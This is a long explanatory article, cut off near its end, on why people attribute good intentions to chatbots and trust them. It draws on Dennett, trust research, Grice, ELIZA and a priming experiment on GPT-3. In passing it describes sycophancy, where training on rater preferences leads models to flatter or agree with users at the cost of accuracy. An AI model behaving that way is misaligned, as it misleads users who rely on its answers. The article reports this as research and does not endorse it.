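# Why people give AI systems the benefit of the doubt

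## What does it mean to give an AI system the benefit of the doubt?

Giving an AI system the benefit of the doubt means accepting its output, or its good faith, before the evidence warrants it. The habit is easiest to see with chatbots, because people talk to them much as they talk to each other.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long his landlord has to return his deposit, but doesn't mention where he lives. The reply expresses sympathy, gives a limit of thirty days and offers to draft a letter. The limit differs from place to place, but he sends the letter without checking the limit. When a friend asks why, he says the chatbot "seems to be trying to help".

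The tenant has credited the chatbot with both competence (it probably knows the rule) and a good motive (it means well by him). A source can easily have one without the other. A kind friend with no legal knowledge is a poor source on deposits, while the landlord's lawyer is an excellent source despite representing the other side. The tenant's remark confuses the two, since he accepts a factual claim because the chatbot seems to mean well.

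### Three ways to predict a machine

Much of the vocabulary for talking about a machine's motives comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, that someone playing chess against a computer might use to predict its next move.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the printed output. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be a pointless and enormous amount of work. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

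From the design stance, the player works out the program's designed response by following its instructions, without considering what the parts are made of. The prediction holds as long as nothing malfunctions. People predict what an alarm clock will do in the same way. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when the clock will ring from a casual look at the outside, whether a spring or a battery drives it.

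By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. A player could still use the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move, given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules, and its information about the board, and expecting the machine to make it. In effect he treats the machine as having beliefs and desires. He now has to assume that the design is good as well as intact, so he will often be wrong about a weak program. The stance is still very useful, because a typical position allows very many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen of them have any merit. This narrows the possibilities even when he cannot single out one move.

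In the 1971 paper the stance carries no claim about what goes on inside. The player may speak of the computer's beliefs or of its information store, and the predictions come out the same. He can switch too, taking the intentional stance as an opponent, the design stance as a redesigner and the physical stance as a repairman. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) carries this reading over to language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots: a description in terms of intentions may be practical, but it is no evidence that the system has any. Dennett's 1981 essay is bolder than that reading allows. There he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. People are free to adopt the stance or not, he wrote, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. A lectern fails his test. One can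 say that it wants to stay at the centre of the world, and it does stay put, but the story predicts nothing that we did not know already. (When the attribution becomes an error in the case of a language model is a separate dispute.)

A person can take the intentional stance toward a machine without assuming goodwill, as a chess player does when he assumes that the machine "wants" to beat him. The tenant further assumes that the chatbot wants to help, and Dennett's account suggests why. We attribute to a thing the desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, so we readily suppose that a product sold as an assistant wants to assist. Dennett also noticed that people are slow to give up such assumptions. When someone acts against our prediction, we first suppose that he did not hear, or does not know English, and only later question his rationality. A user who gets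 a bad answer and concludes that he must have phrased the question badly is giving software the same benefit of the doubt.

Seth Godin, an American writer on marketing, borrowed Dennett's term for a short post on Seth's Blog in June 2024, *The intentional stance*. He wrote that millions of people are joining the early adopters in giving AI systems the benefit of the doubt, which he defined as "a stance of intent and agency". He called this an illusion and added that AI cannot take responsibility. The post is an opinion and offers no data on early adopters. It also fails to separate the stance from the belief that tends to come with it. The belief can be an illusion, but the stance is a strategy for prediction, so it is hardly illusory even when it fails. Godin partly acknowledges this, since he also writes that the stance is often useful and that people should change to a different model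 when it stops being so.

Knowing that a program is not a person does not seem to do much to stop people from treating it as one. In an earlier post on Seth's Blog (2023), Godin admitted that he could not use ChatGPT for more than three minutes without imagining a "weird little person inside", although he knew what the program was doing. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a plausible reason. The intentional stance is a harmless shortcut when applied to a thermostat, but a language model's output is sophisticated enough that people keep attributing a mind to it long after doing so has stopped being merely convenient. Dennett himself came to worry about this, and Crooked Timber (2023), a group blog, quotes him comparing AI systems that pass for human to counterfeit money, which undermines the trust a society depends on.

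### Trust in people and trust in machines

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. Their model has three perceptions feeding that willingness:

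- Ability is skill within some domain. One may trust a technician with an analysis and not with an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do good to the truster, profit aside.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

The competence the tenant grants is ability, and the motive he grants covers both benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues held that these three can vary independently, and gave the example of a mentor at work. She may know the company thoroughly and deal honestly with everyone but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who might then reasonably hesitate to confess his mistakes to her. A mentor who was fond of him but lacked ability could do his career just as much harm.

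The model also includes a propensity to trust, a stable trait that governs how far a person trusts someone before knowing anything about them. The benefit of the doubt starts with this trait. Mayer and colleagues expected benevolence to matter more as a relationship goes on, because the truster has to deal with the other party to learn about it. A chatbot upsets this order because it can express concern in its first reply. The definition covers only parties whom the truster perceives to act "with volition", so a chatbot can qualify if it seems to act that way.

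In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) adapted the idea to machines such as autopilots and process controllers. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They replaced ability with performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), integrity with process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people use it as they intended). Lee and See acknowledged that the last substitution is awkward. Automation "lacks intentionality", they wrote, so loyalty and goodwill, which are central to trust between people, have no counterpart in the machine beyond its designers' intentions. They added that people may still attribute motives to automation when it has human characteristics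 such as speech.

Trust between people, especially romantic partners, is often based first on reliability and only later on faith. Muir and Moray (1996) found that trust in automation can develop in the opposite order. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it. This finding fits chatbots rather well, because companies supply such a description whenever they call a chatbot an assistant.

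Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that chatbots mix the two kinds of trust. The operator of an industrial machine learns what to expect of it through formal training, procedures and repeated observation, and seldom thinks of it as a social agent. But people go to chatbots for judgment and advice they used to seek from other people, so they respond with the same social habits. They take a knowledgeable manner for correctness (authority bias), read human intentions into the system (anthropomorphism), or judge the whole system by one attractive trait, such as fluency or politeness (the halo effect). They may then believe that the chatbot "knows" or "cares". Gulati and Oliver suspect that adding a face would undermine this trust, because text alone puts users at ease by removing the gaze and visible judgment of another person. This may be why many companies leave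 avatars out.

They conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher, quicker and less well matched to the system than trust in industrial automation. This is best read as a hypothesis, since they ran no experiment and call for research to measure the gap. They propose that people should think of a chatbot as a skilled salesperson whose objectives the deploying organisation sets. This usefully directs attention to the organisation, where Lee and See also located the intentions. But it replaces an assumed good motive with an assumed bad one, and a tenant who thinks the chatbot is trying to sell him something may reject a correct answer.

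### Why a helpful tone is weak evidence of a motive

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The trained model can continue text plausibly in almost any tone. Developers then usually have people rate sample replies, fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the chatbot more likely to give replies that score well. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that the reward model tracks the aggregate preferences of crowd workers, not the attitudes of the person typing. The ratings also capture a mixture of qualities, and one symptom is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes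 its replies less accurate. Developers now add other signals, such as whether a program passes its tests, but those relate to competence. Raters tend to like sympathetic openings such as the one in the reply to the tenant, so training had made that opening likely before he typed anything.

One can put the point as a ratio. A piece of evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

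$$\frac{P(\text{warm tone} \mid \text{means well})}{P(\text{warm tone} \mid \text{does not})}$$

The likelihood ratio is well above one for a stranger who stops in the street to help, because people who don't care mostly walk on. It is close to one for a chatbot whose training rewarded warmth, because the chatbot would be warm whether or not it cared, so the tenant should barely change his mind. He would have learned more, at least about the chatbot's competence, if it had asked where he lived before giving any figure.

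### Trust, reliance and calibration

The tenant also acted when he sent the letter. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. What people say can even contradict what they do. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human one, although they said they preferred the automated aid.

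People can also rely on a system more than they trust it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard as decision support for industrial tasks, lists perceived reliability, task difficulty, confidence and context among the influences on reliance. It also finds that the chatbot can save effort but may make the basis of its answers harder to inspect, while the dashboard takes more work but keeps the data in view. Someone may therefore follow a chatbot mainly because checking is tedious. The tenant may have done this, and his remark that it was trying to help may have been an excuse he found afterwards.

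Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable it is on the task at hand. Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits the controllers might have brought. Trust that exceeds a system's capability is overtrust. Lee and See call trust that falls short of a system's capability distrust, but undertrust is clearer, since a system can deserve distrust.

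| | System reliable on this task | System unreliable on this task |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Calibrated: the person uses the system and benefits | Overtrust: the person is liable to follow wrong output (overreliance) |
| **Low trust** | Undertrust: the person goes without useful help | Calibrated: the person checks the output or does without it |

Trust and reliability both come in degrees, and researchers have several ways to measure how closely they match. Lee and See also consider whether a person's trust distinguishes between a system's separate functions, which they call specificity. This matters a good deal for chatbots, which do very different jobs in the same even tone. The tenant may be right to trust the chatbot with the wording of his letter but not about the thirty days.

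Giving the benefit of the doubt concerns when the trust came and on what grounds, so it also differs from overtrust. If the limit where he lives happens to be thirty days, and the chatbot is generally reliable on such questions, the tenant falls in the top left cell of the table, but by luck.

It is easier to match trust to a chatbot's competence than to its motives. One can ask a chatbot a few hundred questions about tenancy law and count the correct answers, but there is no agreed measure of its goodwill. The nearest substitute is what Lee and See call purpose, meaning what the developer built the system to do and whether that serves the person using it. An outsider can at least investigate that, from the company's documents and how it makes money, without settling whether the software wants anything.

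## Why do people read intentions into software that talks?

People read intentions even into things that cannot talk. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed this in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), using a silent film about two and a half minutes long. The film shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened, and only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people. Many took the large triangle for an aggressive man fighting a rival over a woman.

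However, Heider and Simmel had planned the movements and did not compare them with aimless ones. Abell, Happé and Frith (2000) later made that comparison in *Do Triangles Play Tricks?* and found that adults seldom described randomly drifting triangles as having intentions. The impression of intention seems to depend on one shape appearing to react to another. A chatbot creates the same impression in words, since each reply responds to what the user has just typed. The students in Heider and Simmel's study also had nothing at stake, so they may have written that a triangle was angry without believing it. The same doubt applies to much of the research on chatbots.

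### What conversation adds

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, which most historians count as the first chatbot. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence according to a template and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If a user typed that her mother took care of her, ELIZA could ask who else in her family took care of her. When it found no keyword, it replied with a phrase such as "Please go on". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who follows Carl Rogers and largely reflects clients' words back to them.

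Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum noted that the patient supplies this assumption.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Other users accused him of spying when he proposed to look through their conversations. These anecdotes have no comparison group and are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. The wish for privacy shows that people confided in ELIZA, but not that they thought it understood them, since people also want privacy for their diaries.

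Why should words have this effect? *LLMorphism* (2026) points out that for most of human history, nearly all open-ended and meaningful language came from people. The philosopher Paul Grice gave a more specific reason in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners can work out what a speaker means only by assuming that the speaker is cooperating with them. His cooperative principle has four maxims:

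- Quantity: say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear and orderly.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver says that he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She has not said that the garage is open, but her remark would be irrelevant if she thought it was shut, so the driver infers that she thinks it is open and wants him to know. He has to attribute a belief and an intention to her just to understand the remark.

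The same reasoning may explain part of the tenant's mistake about his deposit. A cooperative speaker who knew that the limit varied would have asked where he lived or mentioned the variation. The chatbot did neither, so he could reasonably infer that the limit was the same everywhere. The chatbot never stated this falsehood, but he inferred it by treating the reply as if it were written by someone who knew the law and was choosing what to tell him.

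People keep interpreting chatbots this way because it usually works. *Psychomatics* (2024) argues that language models approximate Grice's principle through the statistics of their training text, and restates the principle for them as requiring a contribution to fit the most probable purpose of the conversation. Their replies are therefore mostly relevant and about the right length. The paper also links Grice's maxims of Quality and Relation to a speaker's private beliefs and experience, where the models' resemblance to a human speaker is most doubtful.

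Grice's principle doesn't imply a good motive. A barrister cross-examining a hostile witness relies on the maxims as much as a friend does, even though she wants the witness to look foolish. Cooperation in this sense means making oneself understood, so a listener who concludes "it wants to help me" has added an assumption. Some linguists also criticize the principle. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021) reviews objections that context affects how far speakers follow the maxims and that relevance may govern the other maxims, but keeps the principle as a useful starting point for studying how people judge conversations with machines.

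Listeners can also stop assuming that the software has intentions. *A blind spot for large language models* (2023) describes starting conversations with ChatGPT in the good faith one extends to a person, then finding on further probing that the conversations had built less shared understanding than the fluent replies suggested. This is a personal impression of an early version. Newer models stay coherent for longer in conversation, so users have fewer chances to notice the problem.

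As a conversation continues, users may attribute a social role to a chatbot as well as single beliefs and intentions. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) argues that people establish each other's social roles by talking and reacting to one another, and that users do something similar with chatbots. Its example is a popular entomology teacher who has to teach music history, which he barely knows. His pupils treat him as an expert because they admire him and he confidently gives vague but credible answers. Similarly, a user might say after one correct answer that a chatbot understood that ants and termites are not closely related, and later think that it understands this as an entomologist would. She has then given it a role, which brings expectations that no single answer justified. A developer that sells a chatbot as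 a therapist assigns the role before the user types anything.

Ferrario and colleagues ran no experiment, so they cannot say how often this happens. But their account helps explain how a series of small, fairly sensible inferences could lead to a large mistake.

### Social habits that need no belief

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford, argued that people apply social rules to computers even when they do not think of them as human. In one experiment from *Computers are Social Actors* (1994), Nass, Steuer and Tauber had participants complete a tutoring session on a computer and then rate the computer's performance. Participants gave higher ratings when they entered them on the same computer than when they used a different one, much as people criticize someone more gently face to face. They were experienced computer users and denied treating computers this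 way.

Nass and Moon (2000) called such responses mindless. They argued that a few cues, such as words on a screen and turn-taking, trigger a social habit before the person considers what he is dealing with. They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a sincere belief that the machine has human characteristics. So if the tenant thanks the chatbot, that is poor evidence that he thinks it has motives.

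The politeness effect may not last. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original study and reported that participants no longer treated the computer socially. She suggested that the effect may hold only for new technology. Politeness to chatbots could also fade as they become ordinary, although chatbots offer many more social cues than desktop computers did in the 1990s.

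### Who attributes more, and when

Some people see more of a mind in a machine than others do. To explain why, *On Seeing Human* (Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, 2007) proposes a three-factor theory in which anthropomorphism depends on how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much a person wants to understand and predict the thing, and how much they want company.

People understand other people in detail, but very few understand language models as well. When a chatbot apologizes, users therefore tend to explain the apology as they would a person's, unless they have learned another explanation. Under the theory, humanlike replies should lead people to attribute more intentions to software, and technical knowledge should lead them to attribute fewer. Mara and colleagues (2026) found support for the prediction about knowledge in a study of lay people and experts, where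 knowledge of AI predicted anthropomorphism of a language model better than personality traits did.

The wish to predict a thing's behavior should matter most when the thing is erratic and the person depends on it. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz and colleagues found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say their computers seemed to have beliefs and desires of their own. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so users would be expected to read the most intention into it when a reply surprises them or when a lot depends on the answer. The motives people attribute can also be unkind, as when they curse a jammed printer as if it were spiteful.

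Lonely people have more reason to imagine goodwill, because imagining an enemy would not make them feel less alone. Epley and colleagues (2008) found that lonelier people attributed more of a mind to gadgets, including an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its owner. Lonely chatbot users should therefore see more of a mind in the system. They would probably also see a friendlier one, although that goes beyond the theory.

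A chatbot makes the theory hard to test because it engages all three factors at once. It writes like a person, its replies are hard to predict and it is always available. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these influences by simulating the users. Language models played both sides of 23,400 short conversations. Each simulated user had a plain description, and some also had one of thirteen added characteristics. The assistant was neutral, sycophantic or prosocial (meaning it encouraged the user's independence), and half the time it also had some facts about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions. The study measured the share of a user's messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for example by asking "What do you think?" or confiding a secret. A model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels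 against those of two human coders.

Nine of the thirteen characteristics raised the share of attributing messages. Attachment anxiety, a fear of rejection in close relationships, had the largest effect, adding 13.4 such messages in every hundred. Extraversion added 12.1, an unmet wish for company 10.2, and the wish to understand and predict 7.6. The assistant's style had little effect. Instructing the assistant to be sycophantic added only 1.0, although it made the assistant present itself as having a mind in 15.2 more of every hundred messages. When the assistant knew facts about the user, this added 3.2 on average, but only two of the four models that played users responded to this, and those two often asked how the assistant knew.

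These numbers describe how language models act out a written character, and a model told to want closeness will naturally ask for it. They also vary greatly with the model. Attachment anxiety added 24.0 attributing messages per hundred when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. Excluding messages that asked for the assistant's view roughly halved the two largest effects. A study by Cohen and colleagues (2026), which Yan and colleagues cite, gives another reason to doubt that users' traits matter more than the assistant's style. It paired a simulation with an experiment on people, and the AI's attributes mattered much more to the people than to the simulated users. The simulation behind these numbers may therefore understate the effect of style, and Yan and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe.

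The simulation's results also differ from the human evidence on the role of knowledge about AI. In the simulation, low knowledge had one of the smallest effects, and simulated users with extensive experience of AI read about as much into the software as those with little. The study by Mara and colleagues deserves more weight here because its participants were people.

Seeing a mind in a chatbot is different from trusting it. Gillath and colleagues (2021) found that people with higher attachment anxiety trust AI less, yet among the simulated users this trait raised attribution of mind the most. Perhaps people who fear rejection see a mind in the chatbot and expect it to let them down.

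### Belief or pretence?

Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA had induced "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people, but they may just have been playing along. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, calls an attribution ironic if the speaker does not mean it literally, as when we discuss what a character in a novel wants, and unironic if the speaker would sincerely endorse it on reflection.

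Surveys do not separate believing that a chatbot is conscious from merely considering the possibility very well. Shevlin reports a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) in which about two-thirds of participants put the probability that ChatGPT has conscious experiences above zero. But someone who puts it at five per cent does not believe that ChatGPT is conscious. The Collective Intelligence Project (2025) surveyed more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, and about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. This is closer to a report of belief, though someone could give the same answer after a passing thought during an absorbing conversation.

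Philosophers who call themselves fictionalists hold that much of this talk is make-believe. Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues in *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026) that users treat a chatbot as a fictional character that answers back and has no author in the usual sense. According to a Neuroscience News summary, *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, this would explain why people grow fond of chatbots yet have few qualms about wiping their memory or switching them off.

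People may be relaxed about resetting a chatbot for reasons other than pretence. They may believe it has some kind of mind that a reset does not harm, or they may never have thought about it. Other people are not so relaxed. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic features in 2023, many users grieved as though a partner had changed overnight. Their grief is compatible with pretence, since readers also grieve for characters in novels, but it fits poorly with the idea that users feel little is at stake.

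A more obvious difficulty is that people act on what chatbots tell them, whereas they wouldn't write to a landlord because of something they read in a novel. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, answers this by treating conversation with a chatbot as prop-oriented make-believe, in which we pretend in order to learn something about the real world. For example, people pretend that Italy is a boot when they locate a town on its heel. On Mallory's view, a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning but do have a meaning within the fiction, and users can still gain knowledge from them. So the tenant could have been pretending that the chatbot meant well while sincerely believing what it said about the thirty days, and could still have been misled if the answer was wrong.

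Pretence may also be hard to keep up. Ferrario and colleagues describe a slide from talking as if a system had some capacity, to acting as if it did, to attributing the capacity outright. They reject a proposal by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) that users can avoid anthropomorphism by thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, because they think playing along is how the misattribution starts. Shevlin has a similar worry about companion apps, whose first-person pronouns and emotional language make it harder for users to stay detached. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the fictionalist account offers some insight but denies that it resolves the ethical concerns about these systems. None of these works measures how often pretence turns into belief.

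The choice between belief and pretence is too simple. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that a speaker could have when calling a chatbot conscious. He orders them roughly by how committed the speaker is to the claim, and thinks that much of the analysis applies to attributions of other human qualities.

| Attitude | What may lie behind "this chatbot is conscious" |
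|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | The speaker gains by implying it and will readily take it back, like a company that markets a "caring" companion |
| Conformist affirmation | It seems to be the expected answer, for instance in a survey |
| Allegiance affirmation | It shows loyalty to a group, such as an online fan community |
| Imaginative affirmation | The speaker treats it as true in imagination, to enjoy the conversation |
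| Acceptance | The speaker reasons and acts on it, perhaps as a precaution, without judging it true |
| In-between belief | The speaker sincerely avows it, but less conscious reactions point the other way |
| Unbiased belief | The speaker believes it on the available evidence and would revise it |
| Biased belief | The speaker believes it and explains contrary evidence away |
| Non-bizarre delusion | The speaker holds a possible but implausible belief rigidly, and it damages his life |
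| Bizarre delusion | The belief forms part of a fantastical system, for instance about a godlike AI |

A researcher can tell some of these apart by presenting contrary evidence, such as an explanation of how a language model produces text. An unbiased believer should become less confident, and a biased one will find a reason to dismiss the explanation. A user who was only pretending has no belief to revise, so she may carry on talking to the chatbot as before, and an observer could mistake her for the biased believer. The researcher would also have to ask her, outside the conversation, whether she thinks the claim is literally true. Even then, she may give the answer she thinks is expected.

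Peters notes that studies of consciousness attribution have relied entirely on self-reports, and suggests supplementing these with indirect measures. A user might deny that a chatbot is conscious but feel guilty after insulting it. In a timed sorting task (an implicit association test), she might respond faster when chatbots are paired with words for awareness. Both measures are ambiguous. People can feel guilty about how they treat a video game character, so guilt is weak evidence that a user believes a chatbot is conscious rather than pretending it is. The sorting task may pick up associations from films about robots.

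Actions taken at personal risk are more informative. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, sought legal representation for it and lost his job. Shevlin reasonably takes the risks Lemoine ran as a sign that he meant it. Such actions don't rule out mere acceptance, though, because a person who treats a chatbot as conscious only as a precaution may make the same sacrifices. Actions are also evidence only of the beliefs they depend on. The tenant showed that he relied on the thirty days when he sent his letter, but he would have sent it even if he had thought of the chatbot as a reference book, so we can't infer from it whether he believed the chatbot was trying to help.

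## Does believing that an AI means well make people trust it more?

Even if the tenant did believe that the chatbot meant well, his case couldn't show that the belief made him trust it. He may have found the answer convincing first, and thought well of the chatbot as a result. An experimenter can avoid this problem by choosing what people are led to believe. She gives everyone the same chatbot, tells some of them that it cares and others that it doesn't, and compares how they respond.

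### One chatbot, three descriptions

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental health support and decide whether to recommend it to a friend. Each person first read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of it. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, one group read that the chatbot merely completed text and had no motives, another that it had been trained to have empathy, and the third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service.

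Only the descriptions differed between the groups. About half the people in each group talked to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the rest to a version of ELIZA. Afterwards, everyone rated statements such as "The agent is trustworthy" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average ratings were as follows.

| Statement | Read that it cares | Read that it has no motives | Read that it manipulates |
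|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3 is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Would recommend GPT-3 to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| GPT-3 gave effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

People trusted GPT-3 about half a point more if they had read that it cared than if they had read that it had no motives. The warning about manipulation lowered trust by about three-quarters of a point. So believing that an AI means well does increase the trust people report, at least in a fairly capable chatbot. The descriptions made no difference to trust in ELIZA, which nearly everyone thought useless. People seem to believe that a chatbot means well only if its replies are good enough to make that plausible.

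The caring description raised every rating of GPT-3 in the table, including the one for effective advice, although the advice came from the same model. This looks like the halo effect that Gulati and Oliver describe. The warning lowered trustworthiness but hardly changed the ratings for effectiveness or people's willingness to recommend the chatbot. Apparently people can suspect a chatbot's motives and still think its advice works. The groups had only about fifty people each, though, and opinions varied widely within them. Among those who had read that the chatbot had no motives, one person was "absolutely amazed" by it and another called it a "worthless attempt at a trend".

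To find out how many people believed the description, the researchers asked each person afterwards whether the chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives, no motive or some other one. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of the caring group and 79 per cent of the no-motive group agreed with what they had read, but only 44 per cent of the warned group did. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* gives 24 per cent for the warned group, referring to GPT-3 users.

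The paper's supplementary tables support the lower figure. They don't list how many people believed each description, but the average ratings limit the possible numbers. Ratings were whole numbers, so a group's average must be a whole number divided by the size of the group. The averages for GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot manipulative (2.38, 2.94, 1.94 and so on) are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a group of 16. By the same method, 52 GPT-3 users had read the warning. Even if all 16 were among those 52, only 31 per cent of the warned users believed it, so 44 per cent is too high and 24 per cent is plausible. Among ELIZA users, 17 thought the chatbot manipulative and 47 had read the warning, so the figure for the two chatbots together is still at most 33 per cent. The 88 per cent must also describe GPT-3 alone, because only about 15 of the 150 ELIZA users thought the chatbot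 cared.

Roughly three in four people who had read that GPT-3 would manipulate them concluded otherwise. MIT News suggests that people may try to see the good in AI as they do in each other. Liu argues that a warning makes people form their own opinion. Another possible reason is that the warning predicted a sales pitch and GPT-3 presumably never made one, in which case people were right to reject the warning. The 88 per cent who concluded that GPT-3 cared are better evidence that people give AI the benefit of the doubt, since half an hour of sympathetic text is a poor reason to think that software cares.

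Some of the 88 per cent may have repeated the description because it seemed to be the expected answer, which Peters calls conformist affirmation. The trust ratings have the same weakness. People who chose "caring" rated GPT-3's trustworthiness at 5.17, and those who chose "manipulative" rated it at 2.38. That gap is much wider than the one between the groups who read those descriptions. But as with the tenant, a good conversation could have produced both the trust and the belief in caring. Nobody had to act on the advice, so the experiment measured stated trust, not reliance.

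### How a belief might confirm itself

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also proposed a feedback loop. A user who thinks the chatbot cares writes to it more warmly. A language model continues a text in keeping with what came before, so a warm message makes a warm reply more likely. The user takes this reply as a sign of caring and writes warmly again. Suspicion would work in reverse, with curt messages leading to colder replies. ELIZA can't complete the loop, because it picks stock phrases by keyword, regardless of the user's tone.

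To look for the loop, the researchers used two programs that score how positive the words in a message are, from −1 to 1, and checked whether the scores rose or fell during a conversation. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was caring, one program's scores for the replies rose by only 0.0007 per message, or about 0.03 over forty messages. The other program's scores rose similarly, but that rise could be due to chance. The users' own messages didn't become more positive on either measure. This fits poorly with the theory that users' growing warmth makes the replies warmer.

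The evidence for a downward spiral is better. When users thought GPT-3 was manipulative, their messages and its replies both became more negative on both measures. On one measure, the users' scores fell by just under 0.1 over fifty messages. However, this result depends on the same 16 people, and the analysis groups them by the motive they reported after the conversation, so a conversation that went badly for some other reason could have convinced them that the chatbot was manipulative. Axios reports that the tone also varied with the description people had read, which would be better evidence because the descriptions were assigned at random.

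GPT-3 is also an old model. Developers now train chatbots to stay pleasant, so suspicious users would probably find it harder to provoke cold replies that confirm their suspicion.

### Which kind of mind people trust

Believing that an AI means well presupposes that it has some kind of mind, and a common worry is that seeing a mind in software is enough to make people trust it. Earlier research gives this some support. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, cite several studies in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had a name, a gender or a voice, although these features didn't affect how well the cars drove. But a voice might suggest that the car is clever, that it has feelings, or both. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had found that people judge minds on two main dimensions. Colombatto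 and colleagues call these intelligence (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling and being conscious), and wanted to know which is associated with trust.

Researchers asked 410 adults in the United States forty questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could switch to it. This advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier. It was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and participants were right 62.7 per cent of the time on their own, so they had nothing to gain on average by following it. They still switched in 58 per cent of the cases where the advice contradicted them, and their accuracy didn't improve.

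Before or after the quiz, participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, such as memory, reasoning and planning, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. When the researchers analysed which ratings rose and fell together, they found the same two groups. On average, participants gave ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

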